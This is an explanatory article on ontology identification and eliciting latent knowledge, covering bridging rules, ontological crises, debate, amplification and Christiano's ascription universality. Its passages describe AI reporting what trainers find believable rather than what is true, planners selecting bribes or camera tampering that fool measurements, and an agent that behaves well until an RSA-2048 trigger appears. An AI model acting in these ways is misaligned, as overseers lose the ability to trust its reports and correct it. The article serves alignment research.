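# Ontology identification: reading out what a learned model knows when its links to human concepts are incomplete

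## What it means for a model and its overseer to use different concepts

Ontology identification is the problem of finding the things people talk about, such as rooms, diamonds or a person's health, inside a model that describes the world in other terms. It matters in AI safety because a learned system can predict events accurately using internal quantities that nobody chose or can name. People who rely on such a system usually also need to know what is happening in the situation it predicts, in terms that let them judge whether the outcome is good. *ARC's first technical report* (2021), a notice from the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety theory, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

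### A room full of molecules

A computer simulation of a closed room might track the position and velocity of every molecule in it, including those in a chair and in the woman sitting in it. The program uses the state at one moment to compute the state a moment later. A system's *world model* is the part that represents a situation and predicts what happens next. (Some authors use the term more broadly. For example, *General agents need world models*, from Google DeepMind, connects it with the mental representations people use to set goals and plan.) A model's *ontology* is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. The simulation's ontology contains molecules, positions and velocities, while the woman's contains chairs, draughts and warmth.

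Temperature is easy to compute from a model that tracks air molecules. In still air, the average kinetic energy of a molecule's motion through space equals (3/2)kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Averaging ½mv² over the molecules and dividing by 1.5k therefore gives the temperature. An average of 6.07 × 10⁻²¹ joules gives 293 kelvin, or about 20 °C. A rule like this, which turns a model's internal state into the value of a human concept, is a *bridging rule*. The name follows Paul Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), which uses "bridging" to describe hypotheses that relate low-level physical facts to high-level ones.

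"The room is comfortable" has no such rule. Comfort depends on humidity, moving air, clothing and whether the woman has a fever. The molecules determine all of these, since two rooms with the same molecules in the same places and motions cannot differ in whether she is shivering, but nobody has a formula for working out comfort from the molecules. A *hidden fact* is something that the model's internal state determines but that no available bridging rule can extract. The *overseer* is the person, team or assisted system that must judge the model's outputs or plans. An overseer with only the temperature rule would know that the room is at 20 °C but not whether the woman is shivering.

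Even the temperature rule requires someone to specify which molecules are the air. The same formula would reveal her fever if applied to the molecules of her body, but the overseer would already have to be able to identify her body. It may also be easier to predict what she will say than how she is, because speech is a pattern of pressure in the air. But she may say that all is well because somebody bribed her.

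A bridging rule can be a procedure rather than a formula. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the Alignment Research Center's full report on the problem, describes a model that stores what is at each point in space. A person cares only whether a diamond is inside a vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The rule searches the points for the diamond and returns whichever of the person's options covers its location.

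Both examples are probably tidier than the mismatches in a real trained system. Christiano and colleagues consider the gap between everyday objects and fundamental physics a useful illustration but an unlikely case. A model might instead work at a higher level than people do, making long-range forecasts from principles about memes and sociology without referring to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messy mismatches, where the model's internal quantities are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human concepts and may not be anything a person would recognise as an abstraction. They give the large language models of 2021 as a possible example, because researchers could recognise some structures in them but not much else, though they accept that these models might mostly use human concepts after all.

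### Goals that lose their meaning

Researchers first encountered this mismatch as a problem with an agent's own goals. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that plans with a model of its surroundings and a utility function, which gives each state in the model a score. If a programmer defines the scores for one model's states and the agent then replaces that model with a better one, the scores don't apply to the new model's states. De Blanc's example is an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. Atoms are not fundamental in a quantum model and may not appear in it at all, so the agent can no longer calculate how well a state meets the old goal.

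One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about the world itself, and an agent may try to manipulate any signal that stands in for it.

His alternative is to translate states of the new ontology, O₁, into states of the old one, O₀, which a function U already scores. If φ maps each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over states of O₀, then U∘φ scores each new state by the average of U over that distribution. De Blanc looks for φ in the structure of the two models, ignoring how anyone has labelled the states. He also fits a map in the other direction, and together the two maps should let each model simulate the other. For example, translating a new state into the old model, applying an action there and translating back should give a result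 close to what the new model predicts directly. Predicted sensor readings should agree too. The search minimises the total disagreement, expressed as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, but the corridor turns out to have five positions. The best map from ten runs of a simple search sends each end to the matching end, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It splits the new middle position between the old second and third, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. Under this map the right end scores 1 and every other position scores 0, which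 is what one would want.

This is an easy test, though, because the sensors single out the right end in both models, so matching sensor readings is enough to identify the only state the goal mentions. If the goal had been the second position in the old model, the same map would have given the middle position in the new model a score of about a half, and the method provides no way to check whether that is correct. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large ontologies. Christiano and colleagues believe that a counterexample similar to those against their own training proposals also applies to it.

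*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a site that explained AI alignment topics, poses the problem of writing Eliezer Yudkowsky's *diamond maximiser*, a program with unlimited computing power that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Two difficulties remain even though this goal looks completely exact. The programmers may not know what the universe ultimately consists of, and so what carbon atoms really are (*unknown substrate*). Or they may know exactly what diamond is but not know where to find it in the agent's model (*unknown representation*).

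The article illustrates unknown representation with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs. Each hypothesis is a program, and only its output has an agreed meaning, such as the next bits from a webcam. Even if one of these programs contained an atom-by-atom model of the world, there would be no general rule for extracting the number of diamonds from it. Asking for pictures of diamonds wouldn't help, since the agent could put pictures in front of the webcam.

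Suppose the programmers require every hypothesis to be a universe of classical atoms, with carbon marked by the number 6, so that a short program can count the diamonds in any of them. The real universe is quantum, so none of these hypotheses describes it correctly. The simplest one that fits the results of quantum experiments is a universe containing a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the output to the webcam. The agent would then choose actions to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer, and nobody can say what this would look like in practice.

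In the missing step, which Arbital calls *utility rebinding*, an agent that discovers nuclear physics redefines carbon as a nucleus with six protons and continues pursuing its goal. The article reports no known candidate formula for this. The step is not purely technical, because the original goal does not determine whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. The article also predicts problems well before the system discovers new physics, because the system may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds without changing its view of what they are.

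A comment beneath the article objects that the problem comes only from the toy example. It argues that nobody would write a real goal by hand into a fixed description of the world, and that a system that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could keep using the same learning after its model of physics changed. This seems a fair objection to hand-written goals, but it is weaker against the problem of unknown representation, because the learned link between the word and the world would itself be stored in the system, in a form that somebody has to be able to check.

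Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, turned the diamond example into a general research question. They asked how, given a world model and goals stated in some ontology, one can locate that ontology in the model, and which types of world model permit this. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a later formal attempt, presents a decision theory in which the ontology of physical states can vary between hypotheses.

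### From the agent's goal to the overseer's question

The work on ontological crises and diamonds is about how a goal can survive a change of ontology. Since 2019, the question has been what facts an overseer can learn from a model that already predicts well but whose ontology is foreign from the start. The problem of unknown representation remains almost unchanged in this setting, while the problem of utility rebinding mostly disappears.

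Christiano and colleagues regard the difference as mostly one of framing, and they credit earlier researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with seeing the problem first. But they narrow the problem in two ways. They assume a model trained by gradient descent, the usual method of training a network by many small corrections. They also ask for good answers only in straightforward cases, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera, and set aside puzzles like carbon-14.

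### Activations, debate, amplification and HCH

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights set by training, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers these layers produce for a particular input are the network's *activations*. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations change with every input, so they are the internal state that a bridging rule for a network would have to read. Training doesn't label the activations the way a programmer labelled the velocities in the molecular simulation. Christiano and colleagues suggest that in a very simple case, a single neuron (one number in one layer) might represent whether the diamond is in the room, and an overseer could just look at it. It is harder when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the activations,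 because a sufficiently complicated function can work out the concept itself instead of reading out something the network already represents.

*Debate* lets a person judge answers that are too hard to check directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. If one debater recommends Bali for a holiday, the other can object that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first can reply that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge follows one line of argument instead of all of them. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. They show that, with perfect debaters and a judge limited to polynomial-time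 computation, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The same judge checking a single answer can settle only problems in NP.

Tests with people have been encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges with limited access to a text could discern the truth about it from debates in which the debaters quoted evidence. But there may be no such readable evidence of a hidden fact. Irving and colleagues note that one cannot usefully debate a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin. One variant of debate, described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), therefore gives the debaters transparency tools to examine each other's internals.

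*Iterated amplification* builds a training signal for hard questions from answers to easier ones. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. On five toy problems, such as finding distances in a graph, the method learned almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. A hand-coded algorithm played the person's part, so the experiments don't show whether people can break up real questions this way.

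*HCH*, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised process behind amplification. A person with a question may pass subquestions to copies of the same process, each of which is a person who can do the same, forming a tree. Nobody could run a large tree, but HCH is a definite stand-in for what human judgement could achieve with enough patience and organisation, which makes it a candidate overseer. If even HCH could not work out some fact that a model's state contains, there is little reason to expect a practical scheme that approximates HCH to do better.

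### Kinds of evidence

Thought experiments and theorems provide different kinds of evidence about whether an overseer can recover hidden facts. In a thought experiment, researchers specify a model and work out whether a proposed method would report a fact that the model's state plainly contains. One coherent failure is enough to refute a guarantee, and Christiano and colleagues count such failures even when the model is unlikely. But a thought experiment doesn't show how often trained systems resemble the example. Theorems state conditions under which one model translates into another, and they apply to a real network only as far as the network meets those conditions.

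In experiments on board games and simulated physics, the experimenter knows the true state and can check every reading against it. But these experiments can only test concepts the experimenter already has. Studies of language models examine systems that people actually use. Researchers can compare a reading from these models with the facts or with what people believe, but they have no independent record of what the network itself represents as true.

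## A physics simulator that hides a bribe

A missing bridging rule does little damage while people only watch what a model predicts, but it can do a lot once they use the predictions to choose a plan. Suppose the simulated room is the office of the woman in it, Alice, and her employer wants her to be more satisfied with it. A plan is a list of actions for the coming month, such as repairing the heating or moving her desk. The simulator, which now covers the whole building, predicts the state of every atom a month later under the plan. The employer then asks Alice to rate her satisfaction from 0 to 10.

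One bridging rule turns the pressure waves near Alice's mouth into words, so the employer can read her rating from the simulated future before choosing a plan. No rule gives her real satisfaction, and no rule gives whether anyone has bribed her. (The plans and their numbers are illustrations and don't come from an experiment.)

Under plan A, an engineer repairs the heating. Alice reports a 7, and her real satisfaction is also 7. Under plan B, nobody repairs the heating and a colleague pays Alice £500 to praise the office. She reports a 9, but her real satisfaction is 3. An employer who sees only the reports will choose plan B, which leaves Alice four points less satisfied than plan A would.

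The simulator correctly predicts that Alice will say 9. It could hardly do so without the envelope of cash, the conversation about it and Alice's memory of that conversation, all of which are in the simulated state as arrangements of atoms. A more accurate simulator would therefore lead the employer to the same choice. Nobody needs to have planned a deception, since a planning program with no concept of bribery could arrive at plan B just because it scores well.

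Christiano's post *Universality and model-based RL*, a companion to *Towards formalizing universality*, raises this problem for a system that separately learns a world model and a utility function, then plans with both. If the model is a detailed physics simulation, the utility function has to identify the people in it and estimate how happy they are. Any fact in the model might affect that estimate, so the utility function needs access to those facts.

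### Searching through more plans

If someone wrote plan B out in English, the employer would see the payment and reject it. But a planning program may search through actions at a much lower level, such as the movements of a robot or the wording of thousands of messages. The bribe would then show up only in what those actions lead to.

Suppose the program draws candidate plans at random, 1 in 1,000 of them contains a bribe, and every plan with a bribe gets a higher report than every honest plan. A bribe then wins whenever there is at least one among the candidates. With n independent candidates, the probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If every honest winner is like plan A and every bribing winner is like plan B, the results are:

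| Candidate plans | Chance that a bribe wins | Average report | Average real satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 7.02 | 6.96 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 7.19 | 6.62 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 8.26 | 4.47 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.00 | 3.00 |

A bribe becomes more likely than not at 693 candidates. The employer sees only the reports, so the extra searching seems to them to be working.

Making bribes rarer only means that it takes a larger search to find one. If one plan in a million contained a bribe, the chance of choosing a plan with a bribe from 10,000 candidates would be back to 1%, but with ten million candidates it would again be 99.995%. The chance depends roughly on the number of candidates multiplied by the share that contain a bribe.

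This result depends heavily on the assumption that bribes always score higher than honest plans. If some honest plans could also earn a 9 or a 10, a longer search would sometimes find one of those instead. But real planning programs often improve a promising plan step by step instead of drawing plans at random, so they could reach a bribe much sooner if there is a gradual path to it, such as from a free coffee to a generous gift.

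Christiano and colleagues describe the same pattern with cameras in place of Alice's report. Their planner searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, and some sequences of actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy humans regardless of what is happening. Researchers call this kind of failure *measurement tampering* and have since designed experiments to study it.

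### More sensors, rules and questions

The employer could install more sensors. The simulator can predict the reading of a thermometer on Alice's desk as easily as her speech, and plan B would fail if the thermometer showed 14 °C. The search would favour plans that produce both a good thermometer reading and a good rating from Alice. One such plan is to bribe her and put a lamp next to the thermometer, but another is to repair the heating. With enough sensors, improving the office might become the easiest way to get good readings from all of them. This would probably work for room temperature, but it is harder to see which sensors would work for whether Alice feels free to complain.

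Another remedy is a bridging rule that finds records of bank transfers in the simulated computers. It would reject any version of plan B that used a transfer, but it would miss cash, a promised promotion, a job for Alice's brother or a threat. It would also flag Alice's salary unless somebody could specify which payments are innocent. Even if the rule removed 90% of the plans with bribes and no others, one in 10,000 of the original candidates would still contain a bribe, so a search through 10,000 would choose a plan with a bribe 63% of the time.

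The original problem also arises with bank records. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020), an essay about facts that a model has learned but that people cannot easily get out of it, contrasts what is on a person's financial statement with how much money the person really has. The person can directly check only what will appear on the statement. The statement may misrepresent who effectively controls the account and what would happen if its owner tried to spend the money.

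The most promising simple remedy is to ask what Alice would say under other conditions, because this requires only the speech rule. The employer could simulate a close friend asking about the office over dinner, or an outside firm running an anonymous survey. If the colleague paid Alice only to mislead her employer, she would probably tell her friend that the office is freezing. Christiano mentions questions like these as an indirect way to learn what a model represents about Alice's thoughts.

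This would catch plan B as described, but the employer would have to put the friend into the simulation by arranging atoms into somebody Alice recognises and trusts. That requires translating human concepts into the simulator's ontology, and the employer has only a rule for translating speech the other way. A search that penalised inconsistent answers would also favour bribes that cover every conversation, or plans that convince Alice that anyone who asks might be reporting back. Each extra question makes successful bribes rarer, but as the arithmetic shows, a larger search can make up for that.

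A simulator that is a trained network, instead of a program based on known physics, raises another difficulty. Christiano points out that randomised experiments can test a claim about what Alice would do, but only under conditions that someone can create. The network might predict accurately what happens in ordinary offices but poorly what happens at staged dinners, and the employer would have no way to find out.

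### When a missing rule does no harm

Most missing rules don't matter. The simulator's state determines how many grains of dust are on Alice's desk, but the employer has no reason to care. A hidden fact causes trouble only if it can differ between the candidate plans, it changes how good the outcome is, and the visible score doesn't reflect that change. A program that can only set the thermostat between 18 and 24 °C, for example, has no way to bribe anyone. If mould under the carpet makes Alice cough, she may rate the office lower without knowing why, and her rating then reflects the mould even though no rule identifies it.

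Let V(p) be the visible score of plan p and U(p) its real value. The loss from choosing the plan with the highest V is the best available U minus the chosen plan's U, which is 7 − 3 = 4 in the example. A missing rule is harmless when this loss is zero. The employer cannot calculate the loss because U depends on the hidden fact, so they need another reason to think it is small. Limiting the available actions is one such reason, and limiting the search is another. With ten candidates, the average loss from bribes in the table is only 0.04 points.

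Christiano accepts that somebody who cared only about facts they could access would have no problem. For example, someone who cared only about living a long time could ask a model that reliably predicts life expectancy which actions would make them live longest, and take those. But he is sceptical about finding one accessible quantity that covers everything people care about. They care about what happens in other people's minds and in places and times too far away to inspect. Their long-term priorities may also take a long time to work out, so even the right standard of judgement may be inaccessible at first.

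### What Alice says and what she thinks

Christiano contrasts two questions: "What will Alice say?" and "What is Alice thinking?" Information is *accessible* by direct check if a person can confirm it using other accessible information. A prediction of Alice's next sentence is accessible because people can wait and listen. Some claims are easier to check than others, but for his purposes a claim qualifies if somebody could test it even once while training the model.

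Information that people can't check can also become accessible by *transfer*, when the simplest model that provides information they can check provides it too. For example, developers might train a model to predict the next minute, hour and day. If the simplest way to do this is a complete physical simulation, it might also predict next month. Christiano finds this kind of transfer doubtful and says he doesn't know whether long-term predictions are accessible. His definition of accessible information starts with whatever people can check, adds whatever transfers from it, and repeats both steps until neither adds anything new; whatever remains is *inaccessible*.

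A good model of what Alice will say may well represent her thoughts, because they explain her speech. But to describe those thoughts to us, it would also need what Christiano calls a "last mile", machinery that turns the representation into a description we can understand. Predicting speech doesn't require that machinery, so the simplest model probably won't include it. Christiano gives other pairs like Alice's speech and thoughts, such as whether a person is coughing and the state of their immune system, or what is on a computer screen and whether someone has compromised the computer.

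By this definition, many ordinary bribes are probably accessible, because investigators sometimes uncover them and developers could train a model on those cases. The hard cases are bribes that no investigation would ever reveal. To recognise those, a model would have to generalise from the bribes that people do uncover.

A reader of Christiano's essay objected that a model might give false answers to questions nobody can check, so information obtained by transfer should not count as accessible. Christiano replied that "What is the weight of Neptune?" counts only if the model transfers to reporting the weight correctly, so an answer of 100 kg would not qualify. He also sketched a more formal version, which he considers less correct. It assigns each accessible question a code and takes the simplest function that turns every code into the right answer. Another question is accessible if the same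 function also turns some code for it into the right answer. The reader responded that an overseer still couldn't distinguish correct transfer from incorrect transfer. This seems right, because someone who has only the model's answer may be unable to tell whether the definition counts a fact as accessible.

### Questions with no settled answer

The question "What is Alice thinking?" may not have a single correct answer. In the comments on *Towards formalizing universality*, a reader argues that nobody can in general deduce an imperfectly rational agent's beliefs from its outputs, because the same behaviour could come from one set of beliefs and good reasoning or from another set and bad reasoning. An interpreter who settles on one set is therefore prescribing beliefs rather than discovering them. Another reader asks whether a program that adds two numbers has a belief about the rules of addition.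 Christiano replies to the second reader that he doesn't assume there is any fact of the matter about what a system believes, and that his definition covers all reasonable ways of ascribing beliefs to it.

The worry that there is no single correct answer partly applies to the office example, which gives Alice a real satisfaction of exactly 3. She may like the view, hate the cold and have no settled opinion overall. Whether somebody bribed her can also be unclear, for instance if a colleague buys her lunch and happens to mention the survey. But £500 in return for a rating of 9 is a bribe on any reasonable account, and if the employer's search has selected that payment, the unclear lunch case doesn't make it any less of a bribe. This is presumably why Christiano and colleagues ask for good answers only in straightforward cases.

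### Answers that please the trainer

An obvious next step is to train the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts. Christiano considers what this training might produce. The original model, M, predicts accessible facts and doesn't answer the other questions. The model people want, M*, uses everything in M and adds what it needs to explain what is going on in Alice's head. M* is more complex than M, so the training must give it some advantage. This looks easy, because trainers can demand plausible and consistent answers about Alice's thoughts, which M cannot produce.

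A third possibility is that a model answers every question x by finding the answer y with the lowest predicted loss. Christiano calls this the *instrumental policy*. The trainers score answers with a loss function, L(x, y), where lower is better. They have to be able to calculate the loss, so its value is accessible and M's machinery can predict it. If the trainers ask whether Alice is satisfied, a model that follows this policy works out which answer they would find most believable and gives that one.

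The instrumental policy may be much simpler than M*, because it only has to replace one question with another that M can already answer. A weak model would carry it out badly because it couldn't predict the loss well. A model that understood its training process would do at least as well as M*, and better wherever the truth looks slightly wrong to the trainers. Consistency checks don't obviously help, because a capable model can predict their results too.

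Christiano suggests several ways this argument might fail. The instrumental policy seems to waste work, since the model first computes what is true and then computes what to say. A preference for using less computation might therefore favour honest reports, but he doesn't see how to use this without giving up the preference for simple models, which he considers important for performance. The truth might also be the easiest story for two models to agree on if they cannot communicate, though he thinks this scheme is unlikely to work. He also doubts that amplification and debate can solve the problem on their own, because some inaccessible knowledge would never come up in either process.

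He accepts that the argument is informal and that its gaps may leave room for a solution. He still worries because of competition. He imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B tests, which compare two options on a measured outcome, and uses only metrics that are easy to check. It would erode everything it couldn't measure, such as code quality and customer goodwill. People who could judge plans only by accessible facts would be in a similar position when competing with AI systems that used the inaccessible ones.

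Those systems would need only one accessible long-term goal that rewards gaining influence. For instance, a system might go from predicting its total reward over the next 50 minutes to predicting it over the next 50 years. People, by contrast, need access to a specific quantity, how well things are really going for them. How much this matters depends on how much important knowledge is inaccessible, and Christiano says he isn't sure how bad the problem will be or how soon it will arise.

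### Designing systems instead of searching for them

Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) uses planetary motion to restate the problem. Suppose a world has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Its researchers train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and the network predicts future positions accurately. Flint presumes that it has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, but nobody can read them off its weights. If the researchers also train it to write an explanation, they have no correct explanation to compare its answers with. They can only reward explanations for being short and plausible, and such explanations may be far from the truth.

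One commenter doubts that the network would have found Newton's laws, since people predicted the positions of heavenly bodies for centuries without them. This weakens the example. It also shows that the researchers would not know whether the network contained a law of gravity, whereas the state of the physics simulator definitely contains the bribe.

Flint blames black-box search, by which he means defining a large space of possible systems, setting up a test and searching for a system that scores well on it. He observes that nobody makes chopsticks this way, with one part of the factory producing random shapes and another scoring them. Engineers designed aeroplanes, microwaves and most other everyday technology by understanding how the parts work, and he thinks AI should be built at least partly the same way.

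Christiano agrees that the success of design elsewhere is a reason for hope. But he says that search is badly outperforming design in AI, and that there is no record of competitive designs to copy. He is more optimistic about design if AI systems do it in the future, because it could then benefit from large amounts of computing power, as search does now. In the meantime he prefers to prepare for dangerous search, and would turn to design if making search safe looked hopeless.

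Another commenter's objection is probably more serious. Suppose somebody designs an AI system and understands every part of it, and the system then reads a book. The designer may understand what it learns from the book no better than the contents of any trained network. Flint replies that there are two levels of search. He wants design to play a part in constructing the basic system, and expects the finished system to search for explanations and plans. But hidden facts can arise at the second level too. The office simulator would be an extreme case, since a programmer could write it from known physics and understand every line, and the employer would still have no rule for finding the bribe.

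## Universality: the standard an overseer would have to meet

The employer could have rejected plan B with the help of an overseer that knew everything the simulator knew about Alice and could explain it in English. Christiano calls the general form of this property *ascription universality*. An overseer has it if people should trust its stated beliefs over any beliefs that someone could reasonably ascribe to the computation it oversees. *Towards formalizing universality* presents this definition as preliminary.

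### Ascribing beliefs

Let A be the overseer, a system that answers questions in a fixed language such as English. People find out what A believes by asking it. For example, if A answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes, it believes there probably are. This test would fail for a system that lied or understood only Spanish, but Christiano needs only a sufficient condition, and people can use an overseer's knowledge only if its answers reveal it.

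Let C be the computation that A oversees. C might not use language, so Christiano allows any reasonable *belief ascription*, meaning a procedure that assigns beliefs to a computation based on its answers, behaviour or internal state. One such procedure gives C questions in some encoding and works out which beliefs about unseen facts would explain its answers. Another assumes that C is pursuing a goal and infers its beliefs from what it does. For example, if we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its move that it expects a particular line of play to go well.

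A third procedure is based on how C's output depends on facts. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, we can say the program knows that 113,327 is prime. Christiano isn't sure this can be made exact, because 113,327 could not have been composite and it is unclear what the program "would have" done.

The same procedures apply to parts of C, or to C under particular conditions. For example, a system that answers differently in English and Spanish can have two sets of beliefs. Christiano requires A to compete with all of these procedures, including odd ones such as treating the chess program as trying to look like a human player.

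The only restriction is that the procedure for ascribing knowledge must not supply that knowledge itself. If a procedure ran a weather model on a thermostat's reading and credited the thermostat with the forecast, the knowledge would have come from the weather model. Christiano has no exact test for this and calls it the biggest source of informality in the definition.

### When one set of beliefs dominates another

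It is tempting to require A's belief about every quantity to be more accurate than C's. No overseer could meet this standard, because good information sometimes misleads. Suppose Ruth and Karim both estimate the chance of rain tomorrow. Both have a barometer, but only Ruth has a satellite picture. The four combinations of readings are equally likely, and each forecaster makes the best use of the available evidence:

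| Satellite picture | Barometer | Ruth's estimate | Karim's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Low | 80% | 60% |
| Cloud | High | 60% | 40% |
| Clear | Low | 40% | 60% |
| Clear | High | 20% | 40% |

When the picture shows cloud and the barometer is high, it stays dry 40% of the time. On those dry days, Karim's estimate is closer to the truth than Ruth's, although Ruth knows everything he knows.

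Christiano therefore compares beliefs from the standpoint of an observer who has beliefs of her own. One set of beliefs, E₁, *epistemically dominates* another, E₂, if this equation holds for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ:

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Here E[X] is the observer's expectation of X, the average of its possible values weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For an event such as rain, X is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the expectation is the probability of the event. *Bounded* means that X stays within some finite range. E₁[X] and E₂[X] are the estimates of X from the two sets of beliefs. Φ(E₁, E₂) is information about those beliefs, and the vertical bar means "given that". The left side is what the observer expects X to be once she has this information. The right side is what she expects E₁'s estimate to be, given the same information.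 If the two sides are equal no matter what she learns about the two sets of beliefs, she trusts E₁ completely.

Let E₁ be Ruth's beliefs and E₂ Karim's. If the observer learns that Ruth's estimate is near 40% and Karim's is near 60%, she can infer that the sky is clear and the barometer is low, so she also expects a 40% chance of rain. If she learns only that Karim said 60%, she expects a 60% chance. The two sides still match, because Ruth's estimate is equally likely to be 80% or 40%, which averages 60%. If she learns only that Ruth's estimate is lower than Karim's, both sides are 30%.

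Now suppose Karim also has a friend upwind who phones him when it is raining there. If the observer learned that Ruth said 40% and Karim said 95%, she would trust Karim's estimate. The left side would rise to about 95% while the right side stayed at 40%, so Ruth would no longer dominate him.

Christiano requires, roughly, that a "nice" Φ be simple to define and *open*. He treats each set of beliefs as an infinite table of numbers, and Φ is open if, whenever it is true, one can confirm it by checking a finite number of entries to a finite precision. "Ruth's estimate is between 39% and 41%" qualifies, but "Ruth's estimate is exactly 40%" doesn't.

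X can also cause trouble if it depends on the estimates. Suppose X is 1 if Ruth's estimate of X is below 50%, and 0 otherwise. If she says 30%, the observer knows that X is 1, and if she says 70%, the observer knows that it is 0, so Ruth can't give a trustworthy estimate. This paradox doesn't arise if X changes continuously with her estimate. For example, if X equals one minus her estimate, she can say 50%. Christiano regards this continuity as the minimum plausible requirement. He isn't certain that the equation is exactly right.

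The observer's trust in an estimate can depend on how it was produced as well as on its value. Two programs might output the same number, one after a long calculation and the other because somebody typed in a guess. The observer may trust the calculation but not the guess, even if the guess is correct.

But A can't dismiss a method just because nobody understands it. Suppose C searches through simple programs for one that correctly labels a set of training images, then runs that program on a new image. The program may respond to a curve that often appears in pictures of dogs. Since the program has worked on many images, the observer would expect the curve to be informative. If A didn't know about the curve, learning what C had detected would change the observer's expectation, so A would not dominate C.

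### An overseer matched to the computation

No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, because some computation will always have more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore defines universality for a family of overseers, with one overseer A[C] for each computation C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, just as a universal computer can run any other computer's programs with only a modest slowdown. Few developers would pay for an overseer that cost a million times as much as the system it checked.

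In the *idealised* version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. Christiano's candidates include a debate between perfect debaters, with more rounds for more complex computations, and max-HCH, a version of HCH with perfect optimisation. The aim is for max-HCH with a budget of kn to dominate max-HCH with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1.

Another candidate has HCH take a question and score every possible string of advice, up to about the length of C's description, by how informative it would be. HCH then answers the question with the help of the highest-scoring string.

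In the *practical* version, A[C] also receives C as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, the debaters might share its weights and activations throughout training, or HCH might use interpretability tools to examine what the network is computing. This gives the overseer access to what it has to understand, instead of requiring perfect optimisation, which nobody can carry out.

Christiano expects a practical version to be universal only if its idealised version is. Even then, he thinks none of his practical suggestions would plausibly be universal without an additional mechanism. The idealised versions also need limits on what their human members read, because arbitrarily complicated inputs could make a person behave badly.

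### The informed-oversight argument

Suppose an overseer trains an AI agent to write original stories and scores each one out of 10. The agent can write an original story that deserves a 6, or copy a brilliant one from an obscure book, which deserves a 1 because it is plagiarism. An overseer who doesn't know the book might give the copied story an 8. Being more intelligent than the agent wouldn't necessarily help, since the overseer can't search every book ever written. The overseer needs to know what the agent knows about where the story came from.

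Christiano uses universality to argue that such an overseer would reward the right actions. The argument has four steps:

1. Let U(a) be the real value of action a. The overseer gives each action the reward r(a) = E_A[U(a)], which is its own expectation of that value.
2. The agent chooses the action with the highest reward. If it chooses a₁ over a₂, then r(a₁) is greater than r(a₂), ignoring ties.
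3. Let X be the difference U(a₁) − U(a₂). Since the expectation of a difference is the difference of the expectations, the overseer's estimate of X is positive.
4. Let Φ be the information that this estimate is positive, together with anything else the observer has learned about the beliefs of the overseer and the agent. By dominance, E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ], which is greater than zero.

The observer should therefore also expect a₁ to be better than a₂. This holds even if Φ includes the fact that the agent believes a₁ would be harmful, because an overseer that dominates the agent has already taken that into account.

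This argument assumes that U is bounded, that the overseer can estimate U and bases the reward on that estimate alone, and that the agent chooses the action with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee the last of these, since an agent may learn some other goal that happened to earn high rewards during training.

The argument also assumes that the agent doesn't later face situations unlike those in training. Christiano considers an agent whose policy is to behave well until someone factors RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. This agent would earn full rewards throughout training. It doesn't really know during training that it will misbehave, so an overseer that knows everything the agent knows could miss the problem. For such cases he proposes adversarial training, in which an adversary looks for situations where the agent would behave unacceptably. The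 adversary doesn't have to factor RSA-2048 to specify a world where the agent sees its factors.

### Whose trust counts

The conclusion of the informed-oversight argument is about what the observer should expect, which may differ from what will happen. Christiano thinks this is good enough. People work on AI safety because they have reasons to expect something bad, and a technique that removes those reasons deals with the problem that motivated the work.

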